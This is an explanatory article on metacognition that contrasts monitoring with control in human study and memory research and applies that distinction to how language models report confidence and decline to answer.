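# Monitoring–control coupling as a requirement for metacognition in people, animals and AI systems

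## Monitoring, control and the link between them

Metacognition is the evaluation and regulation of one's own cognitive processes. Psychologists have studied it most closely in memory, where they call it metamemory. Suppose a student is learning Finnish vocabulary from cards. She reads *kirje – letter* and thinks she has about a three in ten chance of remembering it on Friday, so she puts the card back in the pile to study again. She feels confident that she will remember the next pair, *talo – house*, and sets it aside.

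A student using flashcards can estimate how well she has learned each one and use that estimate to decide what to do with the card. Researchers disagree about whether a creature or a machine must do both to have metacognition. On one view, a self-evaluation counts as metacognition only if it regulates something. The question matters for animals that decline difficult tests and for AI models that can state how sure they are of an answer.

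### Two levels and two directions

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from *Metamemory*, by the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990). They divided cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which receives information about the task and sends commands back. Reading the card and retrieving "letter" happen at the object level, while estimating three in ten and deciding to restudy happen at the meta level.

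Nelson and Narens compared the flow of information between the levels to a telephone handset. Monitoring is like listening, in that information travels up and updates the meta level's model of the object level. Control is like speaking, in that a command travels down and starts, continues or ends an action. The meta level needs this model because a system cannot steer a process towards a goal without representing that process. The object level has no model of the meta level. Two department chairmen can exchange plenty of information about their departments without either being "meta" to the other.

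Control alone provides no information about the process being controlled, just as a person learns nothing by speaking into a telephone without listening. Nelson and Narens therefore concluded that control needs a logically independent monitoring component. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which restates their model formally for language models, keeps that independence, which allows either monitoring or control to occur without the other.

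Koriat and Helstrup warn in *Metacognitive aspects of memory* that it is often hard to say which level a process belongs to. They also point out that control depends on goals and beliefs as well as on monitoring. For example, a student who needs only a bare pass may sensibly skip the cards she knows worst, and an observer could wrongly conclude that she had not noticed how badly she knew them.

### Four judgments and the decisions they inform

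Nelson and Narens distinguished four monitoring judgments and set them beside the control decisions that arise at the same stages of learning and remembering.

| Judgment | When the person makes it | What the person estimates | Decisions it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Before study | How hard an item will be to learn | How to process the item; how much time to plan for it |
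| Judgment of learning | During or after study | The chance of later recalling an item that is recallable now | Whether to study longer or stop |
| Feeling of knowing | During or after study, when recall fails | Whether an item that will not come to mind is nonetheless known | Whether to start, continue or abandon a search of memory |
| Confidence | After an answer comes to mind | Whether that answer is correct | Whether to give the answer or hold it back |

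The three forward-looking judgments do not correlate highly with one another, so they probably reflect different aspects of memory rather than a single internal signal.

Experimental work on the feeling of knowing goes back to Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965). In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, people who could not recall an answer predicted whether they would recognise it, and a recognition test showed that their predictions were fairly accurate. Koriat (1993) cites many later studies that also found above-chance accuracy. Hart explained the ability by its usefulness, since storage and retrieval are fallible and a memory that can check its own contents works more efficiently.

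Nelson and Narens explained how the saving might occur. A quick preliminary feeling of knowing determines whether a search begins, much as a quiz-show contestant hits the buzzer before recalling the answer. Until an answer turns up, the search continues only as long as the feeling stays above a threshold and the person is willing to spend more time. People do take longer to give up on questions for which the feeling is strong.

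When an answer comes to mind, a separate confidence threshold determines whether the person says it aloud. This threshold can change without a change in memory. Nelson and Narens cite experiments in which marijuana increased the number of wrong answers people gave without changing how often they recalled the right one. On Mount Everest, high altitude reduced the number of wrong answers, also without changing correct recall.

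### The loop

A 1960 model of behaviour follows the same pattern. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described purposeful action as a cycle of test, operate, test and exit. An agent compares the present state with the desired one, acts to reduce the difference, compares again, and stops when no difference remains.

Nelson and Narens explain study in the same way. The student first sets what they call a norm of study, the degree of mastery she needs now to remember enough on Friday. She might, for example, want to be 80% sure of recalling each pair.

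1. Test: her judgment of learning for *kirje* is 30%, which falls short of 80%.
2. Operate: she picks a strategy, perhaps a mental picture of an envelope, and studies the card again.
3. Test: the judgment has risen to 60%, so she goes round once more.
4. Exit: at 85% she puts the card away.

Her estimate affects how long she studies the card. If she had misjudged the pair at 85% on first sight, she would have dropped the card after one look, however poorly she had learned it. Nelson and Narens treated introspection like a telescope, as an instrument with distortions worth measuring. They added that a system may use even distorted readings to alter its own behaviour.

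### How an AI model yields a confidence value

Looking for this loop in a language model requires a counterpart to the student's 30%, which researchers usually get from the model's output probabilities or from a verbal report.

A language model produces text in small units called tokens. Before each token it computes a score for every candidate, and a standard formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

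$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature, τ, sets how sharply the probabilities favour the top score. If four answer options score 6, 2, 1 and 1, the leading option gets 97% at a temperature of 1 and 52% at a temperature of 4. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, calculated their main confidence measure this way. They gave models four-option factual questions and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "4" where the answer was due. They then chose the temperature that best matched confidence to accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, that temperature was 4.1, so the raw probabilities had been far too extreme.

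For the verbal report, they showed each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and had it choose among ten grades of certainty from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The verbal grades separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but adding them to the probabilities improved predictions of when a model would decline to answer. Signals decoded from inside a model suggested that both measures capture only part of the richer information inside the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also cautions that verbal reports and probabilities do not measure the same thing, and adds that models asked to put their confidence into words are mostly overconfident.

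### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A reports 60% confidence in every answer, while Model B reports 95% in its six right answers and 85% in its four wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 37 points |
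| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B is off by 5 points on six answers and by 85 points on four, so its expected calibration error is 37 points.

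Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it by pairing each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 24 pairs here, and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties count as half. Model A's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level expected by chance. Model B's right answers have the higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1.

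Memory researchers call discrimination "resolution" or "relative accuracy", and commonly measure it with gamma, a correlation that also works by comparing pairs. AI researchers often call it "metacognitive sensitivity". *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses that term for how well confidence ratings distinguish correct from incorrect responses.

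Control depends first on discrimination. A threshold of 90% makes Model B withhold exactly its four errors. No threshold helps Model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence and so must answer everything or nothing. Once someone has seen the results, they can also remove Model B's calibration error by reading 95 as 100 and 85 as 0, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Relabelling cannot separate Model A's correct answers from its errors.

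Calibration still matters when somebody states the threshold in advance. If both models are told to answer only when they are at least 80% sure, Model B answers all ten questions and gets four wrong, while Model A answers none.

### What the requirement demands

Even a simple program can produce a good confidence value. Given 1,000 interviews, a polling program might print "50%, plus or minus 3 points". The margin is a sound evaluation of the program's own estimate, since about 95 in 100 such intervals contain the true figure. But the program would behave the same way if the margin were 30 points. If accurate self-evaluation were enough for metacognition, this program would have it, and so would anything else that prints an error bar. Requiring a link between monitoring and control is meant to exclude such cases.

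Below their diagram of the two levels, Nelson and Narens sketched arrangements that lack part of it. One is a "spylike mechanism", which has information about a system but no control over it.

In the weak form of the requirement, monitoring must be able to change control for metacognition to serve its purpose. A system that fails this condition might still have metacognition, but its monitoring would not affect control. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) comes close to the weak form when it attributes to Nelson and Narens the principle that monitoring "becomes useful only when it is coupled to control". In the strong form, a system without that link has no metacognition, however accurate its self-evaluation.

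The word "able" matters in both. In Hart's experiments, the feeling of knowing was a prediction that the experimenter checked against a recognition test, and the finding did not depend on participants using that feeling to regulate anything. It would be unreasonable to conclude that they lacked metacognition, since the same feeling could have kept them searching had they been free to search. A defensible strong form of the requirement therefore has to concern what monitoring can do in a system, whether or not it did so in a particular experiment.

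Usage in AI research does not settle whether metacognition requires monitoring to be coupled to control. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, include regulation in their definition of metacognitive monitoring and count it as a failure when a model has signals about its own reliability but does not use them to choose actions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead lists metacognitive monitoring and control as separate abilities, so a model could have one without the other. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found that the word "metacognition" is used much more loosely, often just for a model reviewing and revising its output.

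The requirement also admits some odd cases. If we add an instruction to the polling program to keep interviewing until the margin of error falls below 2 points, it will stop after about 2,400 interviews. Monitoring now affects control in a feedback loop, but few people would say the program has metacognition. So the link is at most a necessary condition, and the kind of link matters too.

### Five questions for an AI technique

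For each finding, Van Duijn and colleagues ask what the model monitors, how we know, and whether the result of that monitoring controls what happens next. A slightly longer list of questions shows the relevant differences.

1. What does the system monitor? It may be the probability of an answer or a verbal report. It may also be a feature of the question, such as its length, and then the system is not monitoring its own processing at all.

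2. What does it regulate? The student regulates her learning. Many AI techniques regulate only whether a finished answer reaches the user.

3. Does intervening on the monitoring signal change the regulation? A correlation is weak evidence, because a hard question could lower confidence and discourage answering by separate routes. Kumaran and colleagues intervened directly, by altering the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. With confidence pushed down the model declined 66.5% of questions, and with confidence pushed up it declined 7.0%. Behaviour alone can leave the matter open. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer, and five of them kept nearly everything, right or wrong. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model that monitored nothing would behave identically.

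4. Where does the decision rule reside? It can sit in the model's trained weights, in the instructions it receives, or in code that someone has wrapped around it. Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o with no numerical threshold in the instructions, and it behaved as if it had one near 77%. In another phase the experimenters wrote the threshold into the prompt.

5. Do the results feed back into monitoring? The student restudies the card and judges it afresh. A model that declines a question and moves on has gone through the test once and stopped there.

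A chatbot's operator might hide every answer with an output probability below 80%. The software would then resemble the student in that it monitors a probability, and changing that probability would change what users see. But the software controls only whether a finished answer is displayed, the operator sets the rule, and hiding an answer gives the model nothing new to evaluate.

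## How judgments of learning guide study

The student put *kirje* back in the pile because she thought she had not learned it. On the usual account of self-directed study, a judgment of learning (JOL) comes first and determines what the learner studies and for how long. Nelson and Leonesio (1988) called this the "monitoring-affects-control" hypothesis. People who set their own pace spend longer on the items they judge difficult, which supports the hypothesis. Koriat and colleagues (2014) say many studies have replicated this finding. Psychologists disagree about the rule that turns a judgment into a decision.

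### Closing the gap

Under the older rule, discrepancy reduction, a learner studies an item until her judgment of learning (JOL) reaches her norm of study, the level of learning she is aiming for. Nelson and Narens described this loop. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003), in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, add that she can close the gap between the two by continuing to study the item or by choosing it again later.

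If *N* is the norm and JOL(*t*) is her judgment after *t* seconds, she studies for as long as

$$N - \text{JOL}(t) > 0$$

The gap in this formula is the one she perceives, so the model makes good study depend on accurate monitoring.

In the model, learners also give priority to the items with the largest gaps. They should therefore choose items with low JOLs earlier and study them longer. By this standard, the more strongly JOLs correlate negatively with priority and study time, the better the learner's control. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. Son and Metcalfe (2000) reviewed 46 experimental conditions from 19 reports (a count repeated in Metcalfe and Kornell, 2003) and found that learners preferred the harder material in 35 of them.

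Some of Son and Metcalfe's own experiments had the opposite result. When time was short, people tended to begin with the long texts and sonnets they had judged easier. They also rated the passages they chose as more interesting.

### Labor in vain

Extra study time on hard items may improve recall very little. Nelson and Leonesio found that people could spend up to 10 seconds more per item and recall hardly any more, which they named the "labor-in-vain effect". Metcalfe and Kornell caution that the evidence is correlational. The learners chose which items to spend extra time on, so we do not know how badly they would have remembered the hard items without it.

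Still, the effect is awkward for discrepancy reduction. If a learner cannot master an item in the time she has, the gap never closes, so a learner following the rule would keep studying the item indefinitely, and would waste more time the more closely she followed it.

One fix is to let the learner's norm fall the longer she studies, so that she eventually settles for less. Another is to change what she monitors.

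### The region of proximal learning

In *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) propose that learners study material just beyond what they already know, where study helps most. The model has separate rules for choosing which item to study and for deciding when to stop studying it. Machine-learning researchers similarly choose which examples a model should train on next.

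The learner first drops the items she believes she already knows. She then studies the rest from highest to lowest JOL, starting with those she has almost learned.

To decide when to stop, she uses a judgment of the rate of learning, or jROL. It is the slope of her JOL over time:

$$\text{jROL}(t) = \frac{d\,\text{JOL}(t)}{dt}$$

A learner keeps studying an item while her judgments of learning are rising quickly, and moves on when their rate of increase drops to some low value *c*. Similarly, in standard models of foraging, an animal leaves a patch once its rate of food intake declines.

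The slope can flatten because she has learned the item, or because she has got all she can from it for now and should return to it later. It can also flatten because she is making no headway, and then she can give up under this rule, whereas under discrepancy reduction she would keep working. Metcalfe and Kornell doubt that anybody experiences this as a calculation. They suggest that a high jROL feels like interest and a low one like boredom. The value of *c* rises when time is short or when easier items are waiting.

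### Four word pairs and one minute

Suppose the student has four Finnish cards and 60 seconds. Her norm is 80%, and her JOLs are accurate. *Hotelli* is nearly an English word, so she can memorize it in ten seconds. Her recall of *omena* improves steadily as she studies it, while her recall of *yhdenvertaisuus* barely improves.

| Pair | JOL at the start | Gain per 10 seconds | After discrepancy reduction | After proximal learning |
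|---|---|---|---|---|
| *talo – house* | 90% | None | 90% | 90% |
| *hotelli – hotel* | 60% | 30 points, then none | 60% | 90% |
| *omena – apple* | 30% | 10 points | 30% | 80% |
| *yhdenvertaisuus – equality* | 5% | 2 points | 17% | 5% |
| Words she can expect to recall | 1.85 | | 1.97 | 2.65 |

Under both models, she skips *talo*. Under discrepancy reduction, she turns to *yhdenvertaisuus* because it has the largest gap, 75 points. Closing that gap would take 375 seconds, so when the minute ends, the card is at 17% and she has not reached the other two.

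Under the proximal-learning rules, she starts with *hotelli*, the card with the highest judgment of learning (JOL) among those she does not yet know. After ten seconds she stops making progress on it, so she spends the other 50 seconds on *omena*.

The outcome depends on how much study time the student has. With seven and a half minutes, discrepancy reduction would bring all four cards up to the norm. A student who quits any card that improves by less than, say, 5 points in ten seconds would never learn the word for equality. She would also give up too early on a card that starts slowly and then suddenly makes sense.

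### Which rule do people follow?

Metcalfe and Kornell argue that the first half of their choice rule can also produce the strong negative correlations in the literature that seem to support discrepancy reduction. In a 1994 experiment by Nelson and colleagues, the correlation between JOLs and restudy choices was −0.99. Participants had to pick half the items for restudy, and a test soon afterwards showed that they already knew more than 45% of all the items. Anyone who dropped the known items had to pick nearly all the others, so the choices could not reveal a preference among the unknown items.

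Metcalfe and Kornell had participants study 24 English–Spanish pairs for four seconds each, give a judgment of learning (JOL) for each pair, and take a test. To exclude pairs that participants already knew, the computer then offered them only the ones they had got wrong and let them restudy half. Participants favoured the pairs they thought they had nearly learned. The average JOL was 37 for the pairs they chose and 25 for those they passed over, whereas discrepancy reduction predicts that people will choose the pairs with lower JOLs.

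People chose in a similar order when they had a whole screen to pick from. In the 2003 experiments, Metcalfe and Kornell showed three Spanish translations at a time, one easy, one medium and one hard. Participants chose the easy one first 70% of the time. They might have done so only because they read from left to right, so Metcalfe and Kornell later used a grid with a column of three pairs for each difficulty. Participants tended to click through the whole easy column before starting on the medium one.

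The evidence on when people stop studying an item is less decisive. In a study with 19 participants, Metcalfe and Kornell asked people for a judgment of learning (JOL) when they finished each item. If people studied each item until its JOL reached a set norm, as the discrepancy-reduction model proposes, the final JOLs should have clustered at that norm. Instead, they were spread over the whole scale, and people gave up quickly on some items with very low JOLs. These quick stops also count against a norm that merely falls with time, because low final JOLs should then come after long study.

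People studied items longer when their judgments of learning (JOLs) for those items had risen more, with a correlation of 0.40. Metcalfe and Kornell interpret this as people continuing to study while they felt they were learning. This is weak evidence that people use their rate of learning to decide how long to study, because longer study may itself cause the larger rise. Metcalfe and Kornell call the measure crude and say that repeated JOLs during study would be better.

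In the 2003 experiments, learners spent most of their time on items of medium difficulty, where study helped most. Kornell and Bjork (2007), citing work by Kornell and Metcalfe, report that people who cannot master everything choose the easiest items they have not yet learned, and that those who did not follow this pattern performed poorly.

In *The efficacy of self-paced study in multitrial learning*, De Jonge, Tabbers and colleagues gave English speakers lists of Dutch–English word pairs, with the same total study time for everyone. Self-paced study led to better recall than three of four fixed schedules and tied with the fourth, which showed each pair 12 times for two seconds. Their correlations suggested that spending more time on difficult pairs than on easy ones may help. If so, preferring easy items is good advice mainly when study time is short.

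### Do the judgments cause the choices?

Both models assume that the learner's judgment of learning (JOL) affects how she studies. The experiments described so far do not establish this, since weak memory could lower the JOL and separately lead her to restudy the card. Study time poses a further problem, since there is evidence that control can also affect monitoring (Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson, 2006).

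Metcalfe and Finn (2008), in *Evidence that judgments of learning are causally related to study choice*, looked for cases in which people's judgments of learning did not match their memory. In their first experiment, people learned word pairs over two trials. Each pair appeared four times, either three times on the first trial and once on the second, or once on the first and three times on the second. By the end of the second trial, people recalled both kinds of pairs equally well.

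Their JOLs still differed. Learners rely on their memory of how they did on an item in the previous test, and participants had done badly on the pairs with only one early presentation. Their immediate JOLs on the second trial were therefore lower for those pairs, although they had by then learned them as well as the others. When participants chose what to restudy, they followed these illusory JOLs and favoured the pairs they wrongly believed they knew less well.

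In the second experiment, Metcalfe and Finn delayed the judgments, which removed the bias from the JOLs, and the bias in the study choices disappeared as well. This answers the objection that people may want to restudy whatever they saw only once at the start, regardless of their JOLs.

The third experiment produced the illusion differently, using word pairs whose association runs mainly in one direction. *Kitten* readily brings *cat* to mind, but *cat* seldom brings *kitten* to mind. With both words on the screen, forward pairs (*kitten*, *cat*) and backward pairs (*cat*, *kitten*) look equally easy, and people gave them similar JOLs. They later recalled far fewer of the backward pairs. Their study choices again matched their JOLs, so they did not give the backward pairs the extra study those pairs needed.

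These experiments are much better evidence that judgments of learning (JOLs) guide study choices than a correlation across easy and hard items. In the first experiment, JOLs differed while recall was equal, and in the third, recall differed while JOLs were alike. Choices followed the JOLs both times, which should not have happened if actual memory strength were driving judgments and choices separately.

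Some doubt remains about whether the judgment itself guides study. Metcalfe and Finn changed the presentation of the pairs and the timing of the judgment, but they could not change the judgment directly, as Kumaran and colleagues could with a language model's confidence. Remembering a failure on the first test might make an item feel weak, and that feeling might separately lower the stated JOL and prompt restudy. The stated JOL would then be only a report of the feeling. This makes little difference to the coupling requirement if the feeling is itself a form of monitoring, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the stated JOL controls study.

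### Better monitoring, better test scores

If monitoring guides study, people who monitor more accurately should learn more, but studies had long failed to show this clearly. In a 1992 study by Begg and colleagues, the group that monitored less accurately even did better on the test. Thiede and colleagues point out that the experimenters had fixed the time for every item, so accurate monitoring could hardly help participants, who were not free to act on it.

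They therefore tried to improve learners' monitoring while still letting them choose what to restudy. Sixty-six students read six encyclopedia texts of between 1,100 and 1,600 words. One group wrote five keywords for each text after reading all six, a second group wrote them immediately after reading each text, and a third wrote none. All the students then rated how well they had understood each text and took a test. They saw only their total score, chose which texts to reread, and took a longer test.

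Students who wrote keywords after a delay were much better at judging which texts they had understood than students who wrote them right after reading. Just after reading, words from even a poorly understood text are still in mind. Later, a reader who struggles to think of five keywords can tell how little she remembers.

| Group | Correlation between rating and rereading | First test: chosen texts | First test: other texts | Second test: chosen texts | Second test: other texts |
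|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed keywords | −0.79 | 27% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Immediate keywords | −0.35 | 43% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| No keywords | −0.36 | 44% | 55% | 57% | 60% |

The delayed group chose to reread texts on which they had scored 27% and skipped those on which they had scored 78%. By comparison, the other groups chose almost at random. All three groups had scored about the same overall on the first test, and they reread similar numbers of texts, averaging between two and three. On the second test, the delayed group got 69% of the repeated questions right, against 53% and 56% for the others. Their lead on new questions was nearly as large.

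This study is useful here because the students could choose what to reread, which lets us trace a difference in monitoring through to a difference in learning. The evidence is not conclusive, because recalling keywords after a delay is itself a kind of memory practice and may have made the later rereading more productive. The equal scores on the first test show only that this practice had not yet helped by then.

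The result also does not settle the dispute between the models, although Thiede and colleagues present it as support for discrepancy reduction. Scores on the chosen texts rose from 27% to 71% after a rereading. These texts were both badly learned and quick to improve, so a student who sought the fastest gains would have picked them too.

Students can also monitor their learning accurately and still study badly, because errors in control can lead to bad study decisions just as errors in monitoring can (Kornell and Bjork, 2008). Karpicke (2009) gives an example. Students may be right that they can recall an item today, but they tend to believe this means they have learned it, so they stop practising and remember it poorly later.

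### Deciding what not to study

Learners do not always use an accurate judgment of learning (JOL) when deciding what to study. Robey, Dougherty and Buttaccio (2017), in *Making Retrospective Confidence Judgments Improves Learners' Ability to Decide What Not to Study*, had 311 students learn word pairs and try to recall 56 of them. After each attempt, one group rated their confidence that their answer was correct. A second group made a JOL about recalling the pair at the end of the experiment. The third group typed a random number. Everyone then said whether they would restudy the pair if they could.

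The students who made JOLs wanted to restudy 55% of the pairs they had just recalled correctly, compared with 29% for those who rated their confidence. The groups did not differ meaningfully on the pairs they had got wrong, so the confidence group's advantage lay in choosing fewer pairs they had already recalled.

JOLs predicted final recall nearly as well as confidence did, with average rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.55, so poor monitoring does not explain the gap. The difference was in how strongly each judgment was linked to the choice to restudy, with correlations of −0.36 for confidence and 0.04 for JOLs. Students took account of whether they had recalled the word and how fast when they made their JOLs, but considered neither when they decided a moment later whether to restudy it.

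This conflicts with Metcalfe and Finn's results, perhaps partly because of the design. The restudy question was hypothetical, so asking for too much restudy had no consequences. An average near zero could also come from combining people with opposite policies, some choosing their weakest pairs and others the pairs they had almost learned.

Even when people actually restudy the items they choose, their judgments of learning (JOLs) don't necessarily determine those choices. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* (2026) points out that a choice, unlike a judgment, commits a person to an action. Someone might give low JOLs to 40 of 60 items but be unwilling to put in the effort to restudy all 40.

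Asking for judgments of learning (JOLs) can also change how many items learners choose to restudy. In one experiment in *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* (2026), learners selected 36% of items for restudy if they had made JOLs and 32% if they had not. Robey and colleagues found a larger difference, with learners choosing about 30 of the 56 pairs when they made JOLs and 23 when they made no judgment. Researchers who ask for JOLs to study how monitoring guides restudy may therefore be changing the process they are trying to observe.

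The students who typed random numbers wanted to restudy 38% of the pairs they had recalled correctly. This was clearly fewer than in the JOL group, but the comparison with the confidence group was inconclusive. Rating confidence therefore led to better restudy choices than making a JOL, but not clearly better than making no judgment. Even though nothing prompted them to evaluate themselves, the students who typed numbers still based their choices partly on how quickly a word had come to mind.

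## How effort shapes judgments of learning

The students who typed numbers found out something about their memory by using it, because words that came to mind slowly seemed less well learned. Learners may also find out about their memory by studying. In *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006) argue that people often spend as long on an item as it requires, then base their judgment of learning (JOL), or how well they think they know the item, on how hard they had to work.

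### Time that does not pay

The argument starts from an unpublished study Koriat ran in 1983. One group learned word pairs at their own pace. Each person in a second group was matched with someone in the first and studied every word pair for that person's average time. Other people rated how easy each word pair would be to learn.

Across pairs, the time the first group chose to spend studying correlated −0.80 with recall in the second group, which had spent equal time on every pair. The first group spent longer on some pairs because those pairs were harder to learn.

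Spending more time on difficult items did little to make up for their difficulty. Rated ease correlated 0.76 with recall when study times were fixed and 0.82 when learners set their own. If the extra time had made up for difficulty, the second correlation should have been clearly lower. The learners seem to have known this. In a second experiment, Koriat asked for judgments of learning after study, and the self-paced group's judgments correlated 0.95 with rated ease.

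Discrepancy reduction predicts similar final judgments of learning (JOLs) for hard and easy pairs, so it doesn't easily explain why learners keep putting extra time into hard pairs while believing, correctly, that they will still forget them. Koriat and colleagues found this pattern again in 2006 with 40 students. The half who set their own study times spent 7.0 seconds on hard pairs and 3.8 on easy ones, but the gap in recall between hard and easy pairs was about as large as in the half with fixed times.

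### The memorizing-effort heuristic

One answer is that the student spends longer on a harder word without deciding to, just as a cyclist takes longer over a steep hill than a gentle one. The cyclist knows afterwards from her tired legs that the hill was steep. Likewise, the student works on *yhdenvertaisuus* until she has some hold on it, and the struggle leaves her feeling that she will forget it.

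Koriat and colleagues call this the memorizing-effort heuristic: the more effort an item took to memorize, the less likely people are to recall it later. They think people apply it without noticing and experience only the resulting feeling of knowing the item well or badly. They compare this to William James's 1884 proposal that we are afraid of the bear because we run from it, rather than running because we are afraid.

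Koriat (2015) stresses in *Knowing by Doing* that the cue is felt effort; study time is only a convenient measure of it. People can still feel that a pair is hard to learn when someone else sets their study time. In the 2006 replication, they predicted their own recall about as well as the self-paced learners did, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.48.

Learners do sometimes decide to work harder, for instance on a word that is certain to be in the exam. Koriat and colleagues call that goal-driven regulation, and call it data-driven when the item itself determines how long study takes. They give no formula, but their idea amounts to splitting study time into a data-driven part *d* and a goal-driven part *g*, with opposite effects:

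$$\text{JOL} = a - \beta d + \gamma g \qquad (\beta, \gamma > 0)$$

If pairs differ only in *d*, JOLs should fall as study time rises. If they differ only in *g*, JOLs should rise with study time, because the learner believes her extra work has helped.

### Longer study, lower judgments

In Experiment 1, 20 students at the University of Haifa studied 60 Hebrew word pairs, half of them related in meaning. They spent as long as they liked on each pair and then estimated their chance of recalling it. The instructions were to remember as much as possible while keeping the total time short.

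The researchers split each student's pairs at the median study time. Students spent an average of 4.8 seconds on the quicker half and gave those pairs a mean JOL of 68%, compared with 10.7 seconds and 44% for the slower half. Study time and JOL were negatively correlated for all 20 students.

About four months later, the researchers called the students back for a surprise test. Recall was very poor, but it was higher for the quickly learned pairs (10.9%) than for the slow ones (3.9%), so the heuristic had some validity. It accounted for only part of the students' accuracy, since the correlation between JOLs and recall was 0.22 and fell only to 0.16 when the researchers controlled for study time.

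An obvious objection is that a student may see at a glance that a pair is hard, and this first impression may both lengthen her study and lower her JOL. Her JOL would then not depend on effort. Koriat and colleagues admit that this is difficult to refute. When they controlled for difficulty as rated by other people, the correlation between study time and JOLs weakened from roughly −0.4 to −0.24, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different kinds of correlation. Other people's ratings also miss whatever makes a pair hard for a particular student.

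Two further experiments weaken the objection but do not rule it out. In one, students judged some pairs immediately and others only after studying a block of 20. The difference in JOLs between quick and slow pairs was 18 points for immediate judgments and 10 for delayed ones, as one would expect if the memory of effort fades. In the other, students went through the list four times, and their JOLs increasingly tracked their own study times rather than other people's difficulty ratings.

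### Adding rewards and time pressure

If effort can come from the item or from the learner's goals, an experimenter should be able to produce both patterns in one task. Experiment 5 did this by offering 16 students one point for recalling some pairs and three points for others, with the value shown on screen before each pair. Experiment 6 added severe time pressure, and Experiment 7 replaced word pairs with reasoning problems and JOLs with confidence judgments.

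| Experiment | Judgment as time increases, reward held equal | Judgment as time increases with reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5: word pairs | Falls by 7 to 8 points per second | Rises from 63% to 67% |
| 6: word sets under time pressure | Rises from 27% to 50% | Rises from 30% to 46% |
| 7: reasoning problems | Falls from 73% to 61% (1 point) and from 77% to 63% (5 points) | Rises from 67% to 70% |

In Experiment 5, students spent 4.2 seconds on a three-point pair and 3.5 on a one-point pair, and were more confident of remembering the three-point pairs. But among pairs worth the same number of points, those that took longest got the lowest judgments of learning (JOLs). On the first pass through the list, each extra second of study was associated with a JOL about 5 points higher across the two reward levels, but 7 to 8 points lower among pairs of equal value.

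The added confidence was unfounded, since students recalled 68.8% of the one-point pairs and 68.7% of the three-point pairs. They may have believed that trying harder must help, or the reward itself may have made them more hopeful. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed reward and study time together.

In Experiment 6, the researchers wanted learners to resist spending extra time on the hard items. They used 22 sets of six Hebrew words, half of them on a common theme and half unrelated, but told students that there were 40 sets and only 15 minutes to study them. Two circles on the screen filled up at intervals to show how much time had passed and how few sets the student had covered. At the test, students saw five words of a set and had to supply the sixth.

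Students who could earn the same reward for every set spent 13.5 seconds on easy sets and 9.5 on hard ones. Their judgments of learning and their recall both rose with study time, even among sets of equal value, with recall rising from 14% to 31%. Koriat and colleagues infer that students quickly assessed each set and used that assessment to decide whether to keep studying it. This would be monitoring guiding control, the usual direction.

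Time pressure alone did not produce this. In a pilot with the original word pairs, students in a hurry still seemed to spend longer on the hard ones. The researchers' impression was that when a pair takes only a few seconds, people would rather finish it than stop to consider whether it is worth finishing. Difficulty also explains some of the rise in JOLs, since the easy sets got both more time and higher JOLs. But controlling for difficulty lowered the correlation only from 0.42 to 0.34.

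In Experiment 7, 46 students worked on two kinds of figural problem, each with four possible answers. They spent an average of 38.7 seconds on problems worth five points and 34.8 seconds on those worth one point. They were more confident in their answers to the five-point problems, but not reliably more accurate. Among problems worth the same number of points, they were less confident in the answers that took them longer.

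One kind of problem was so hard that students scored 24.5%, no better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 68%. The time they took to answer had no relation to whether they were right, but they were still less confident in their slower answers. This suggests that their confidence reflected a heuristic of treating effort as a reason for doubt, rather than direct access to the quality of their answers.

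### How the two directions combine

In Experiments 5 and 7, both directions operated at once, which Koriat and colleagues call the simultaneous mode. A student may spend an hour on a chapter partly because it is badly written and partly because it matters for the exam. To judge how well she knows it, she has to divide the hour between these causes, since time spent because of the bad writing should lower her estimate and time spent because of the exam should raise it. It is unclear how she does this, and the 2006 paper does not explain it.

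The paper also concedes that its evidence is mainly correlational. In *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014) therefore directly led learners to attribute differences in their own study time either to the items or to their goals. This changed how JOLs related to study time. The same happened when learners interpreted someone else's study time.

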